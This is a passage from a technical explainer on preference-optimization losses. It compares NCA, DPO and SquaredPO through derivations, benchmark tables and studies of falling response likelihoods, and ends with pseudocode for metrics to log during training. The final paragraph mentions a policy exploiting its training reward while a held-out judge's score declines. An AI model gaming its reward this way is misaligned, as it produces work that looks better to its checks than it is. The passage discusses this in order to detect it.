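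$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^K p_i\log\sigma(a_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^K\log\sigma(-a_i).$$

The first term raises each log-ratio, weighted by the reward softmax, and the second lowers all of them with equal weights. Together they give candidate $i$ the gradient $\frac{1}{K}\sigma(a_i) - p_i\,\sigma(-a_i)$. At the start of training this is $\frac{1}{2}(\frac{1}{K} - p_i)$, half of InfoNCA's gradient, so the two losses initially push the log-ratios in the same direction.

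Shifting every log-ratio by the same constant changes the NCA loss but not the InfoNCA or EXO loss. In the four-response example, the NCA loss is smallest at $a_i = \log(Kp_i)$, which gives 0.95, −0.05, −1.05 and −2.05. Subtracting 5 from each raises the loss from 1.16 to 4.58. With the true normalizer and $b = 1$, the NCA optimum is $a(y) = r/\tau - \log Z$, which has no free constant.

The strength of this anchor depends on $b$. If all log-ratios have fallen by 5, the total upward push on the $a_i$ exceeds the downward push by 0.99 at $b = 1$, by 0.24 at $b = 0.1$ and by only 0.025 at $b = 0.01$, the default for UltraFeedback. With a small $b$, the log-ratios can fall fairly far before NCA pushes them back up noticeably.

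NCA can also keep likelihoods from falling as far as the target policy requires. When four candidates are equally bad, each has $Kp_i = 1$, so the loss keeps their log-ratios at zero. If 1% of answers are good, NCA's optimum at $K = 4$ and $b = 1$ (the soft best-of-$K$ distribution) makes bad answers only 3% less likely, while the target policy makes them 60% less likely.

### NCA on reasoning tasks and on general instructions

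In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the larger Mixtral 8×7B on preference pairs, using either NCA or DPO, and compared the resulting benchmark scores. The pairs came from UltraInteract, which covers reasoning tasks, and UltraFeedback. Both losses used $b = 0.1$.

| Benchmark | 7B, before | 7B, DPO | 7B, NCA | 8×7B, before | 8×7B, DPO | 8×7B, NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
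| BBH-Hard (reasoning) | 60.9 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
| LeetCode (coding) | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| GSM-Plus (math) | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| MATH | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| TheoremQA (math) | 7.0 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 25.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| SVAMP (math) | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
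| ASDiv (math) | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| Average | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

On the 7B model, almost all of NCA's ten-point lead comes from GSM-Plus, SVAMP and ASDiv, three sets of elementary word problems. On HumanEval, NCA scored below both DPO and the starting model. On the larger model, DPO hurt performance, while NCA mostly avoided this and gained 1.6 points on average over the starting model. The shared $b$ also means that Chen and colleagues did not tune DPO separately, so DPO may have collapsed on word problems simply because it moved too far from the starting model.

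Their sweep over $\tau$ and $b$ on UltraFeedback shows evidence of that kind of collapse. Some DPO settings failed badly once the policy had moved far from the reference model, while NCA's MT-bench scores varied less. The anchor explains this smaller variation well, since it limits how far a bad setting can move the log-ratios.

In the earlier comparison on general instructions with four scored responses, NCA scored two points below InfoNCA on AlpacaEval but slightly above it with human raters, so the comparison does not show which loss is better. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for math and coding, where correct answers are rare and staying close to the preferred response matters. They think DPO may suit general instructions better, because the data contain no single right answer.

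### Whether falling likelihood does the damage

Chen and colleagues attribute NCA's lead on reasoning to its stable likelihoods, but NCA and DPO differ in their whole loss, so comparing them cannot isolate that cause. Pipano and colleagues tracked the fall in likelihoods over a longer run, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries for four epochs. They compared DPO with SquaredPO, a loss they designed to limit displacement. The table gives the percentage of the trained models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the starting model's.

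| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

Among preferred responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. The longer runs are consistent with the view that this displacement is harmful. After one epoch, however, the likelihoods of preferred responses had already fallen further under DPO than under SquaredPO, yet the two models scored about the same on MT-bench (7.925 and 7.924).

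The formula for SquaredPO suggests another interpretation. It replaces the log-ratio $\log t$, where $t = \pi_\theta/\mu$, with $(\log t)/t$. At the experiment's coefficient of 0.01, DPO reaches a margin of 1 only when the two log-ratios are 100 apart, while SquaredPO reaches it once the rejected response has a log-ratio of about −3.4. SquaredPO therefore puts much less pressure on the policy to move, and its win rates near 50% show neither decline nor improvement. The experiment shows that a loss that moves the model less also degrades it less, but leaves open whether the falling likelihood of the preferred responses causes the degradation.

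Two studies that varied likelihood more directly found no simple link between likelihood and performance. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with several losses and settings. Win rates, determined by a private reward model, were highest when the preferred responses had a moderate likelihood. Factual recall on two question-answering datasets rose with likelihood. Adding a supervised loss term on the preferred response affected results only when it changed the likelihood. The settings also changed more than likelihood, so its effect is hard to isolate.

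In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) projected the gradient so that training raised the preferred response's log-probability and lowered the rejected response's or kept it constant. Trained this way on each of two instruction datasets, Mistral-7B scored lower on WildBench than with DPO at every DPO setting they tried. On Arena-Hard it scored 19.6% against 18.5% to 23.4% for DPO with one dataset, and 24.0% against 25.4% to 30.0% with the other. It did better than DPO across eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

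Won and colleagues interpret falling likelihoods as part of learning to follow general instructions. The reference model already tends to give preferred responses high probability, and learning many styles at once spreads that probability more widely. Their interpretation relies on entropy estimates that they admit are sometimes unstable, but their results match those of Shi and colleagues. *AlphaPO* (2025) likewise treats moderate likelihood displacement as useful and excessive displacement as harmful.

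The difference between tasks plausibly arises because a good summary has many good paraphrases, so probability that leaves one can move to another, whereas an arithmetic problem has few correct answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the small number of correct answers as the reason for reports that DPO tends to hurt math and reasoning. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that DPO guarantees only a relative gain for the preferred response, and that a fall in that response's absolute likelihood need not harm performance while the margin keeps growing. Pipano's later epochs show that this claim has limits.

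Keeping the preferred response's likelihood from falling is also not enough to produce the best model. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that, for Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback, two methods that do this performed worse than MixDPO, a curriculum that keeps difficult pairs in the data. One method penalizes the model when the preferred response's likelihood drops below its likelihood under the reference model, and the other adds a supervised term.

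### What to log during a run

The code below assumes a small validation set with $K$ candidates from the reference model for each prompt, and a fresh sample from the policy at every checkpoint.

```
# Fixed candidates
lr    = pol - ref                      # log-ratios
shift = mean(lr)                       # estimates -KL(mu || pi_theta)
top   = mean(lr of best-scored candidate)
ess_p = mean(1 / sum(p^2))             # reward softmax
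ess_q = mean(1 / sum(q^2))             # policy softmax
tied  = share of sets where max(r) == min(r)

# Fresh samples y from the current policy
kl    = mean(log pi_theta(y|x) - log mu(y|x))
judge = mean score of y from a judge not used in training
```

A slightly negative `shift`, the mean log-ratio, is normal. At the target policy, it equals the mean of $r/\beta$ minus $\log Z$, which the trainer can estimate from the rewards alone. For the four-response example, this is −0.55 at $\beta = 1$, so −20 would mean that the policy has drifted far past the target. At $\beta = 0.05$ it is −28.6, which short runs rarely approach, so comparing successive checkpoints is more useful. If `top` also falls below zero, the trainer should read some newly sampled answers to see what has replaced the preferred ones. On math or factual tasks, a negative `top` is reason enough to stop early or try NCA.

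The KL on fresh samples detects drift that the fixed candidates miss. In the earlier example where half of the policy's probability moves to a garbled answer, the log-likelihoods of the ordinary candidates fall by only 0.69 each, but the KL on fresh samples is 6.2. The KL can also stay small while the mean log-ratio falls sharply. If the reference model writes in two styles equally often and the policy almost stops using one, with a log-ratio of −20 for that style, the mean log-ratio is about −9.7 but the KL is only 0.69. In that case the policy has lost variety without producing strange text.

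Shi and colleagues found two further warning signs in the next-token probabilities. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy over the ten most likely tokens rose at first, and performance often peaked at about the time this entropy began to fall. Under a hinge loss, the entropy kept rising, but the total probability of those ten tokens fell as the text became more random.

The effective sample size of the labels, `ess_p`, stays constant when the candidates are fixed. A value near 1 means the labels are almost one-hot, and a value near $K$ means the scores barely distinguish the candidates. The policy's effective sample size starts at $K$ and should approach `ess_p`. If it drops well below `ess_p`, the policy separates the candidates more sharply than the rewards justify. When $b$ is small, the policy's value stays near $K$ even after large changes in the policy, so a steady value there doesn't show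 that the policy has changed little.

Sets of responses with equal scores provide little training signal for a softmax loss. Such ties are common when a program marks answers only as right or wrong. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight responses in a set will be wrong 66% of the time. When a large share of sets are tied, the remedies are to sample more responses per prompt, use easier or harder prompts, or use a finer-grained reward.

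If the training reward rises while a held-out judge's score falls, the policy is exploiting the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimization across KL budgets for DPO, IPO and SLiC (a hinge loss), on models from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Plotting the judge's score against `kl` shows where the score peaks, and the checkpoint at the peak is the one to keep. Choosing the checkpoint this way biases its score upward, so the final evaluation needs new prompts and preferably a second judge.
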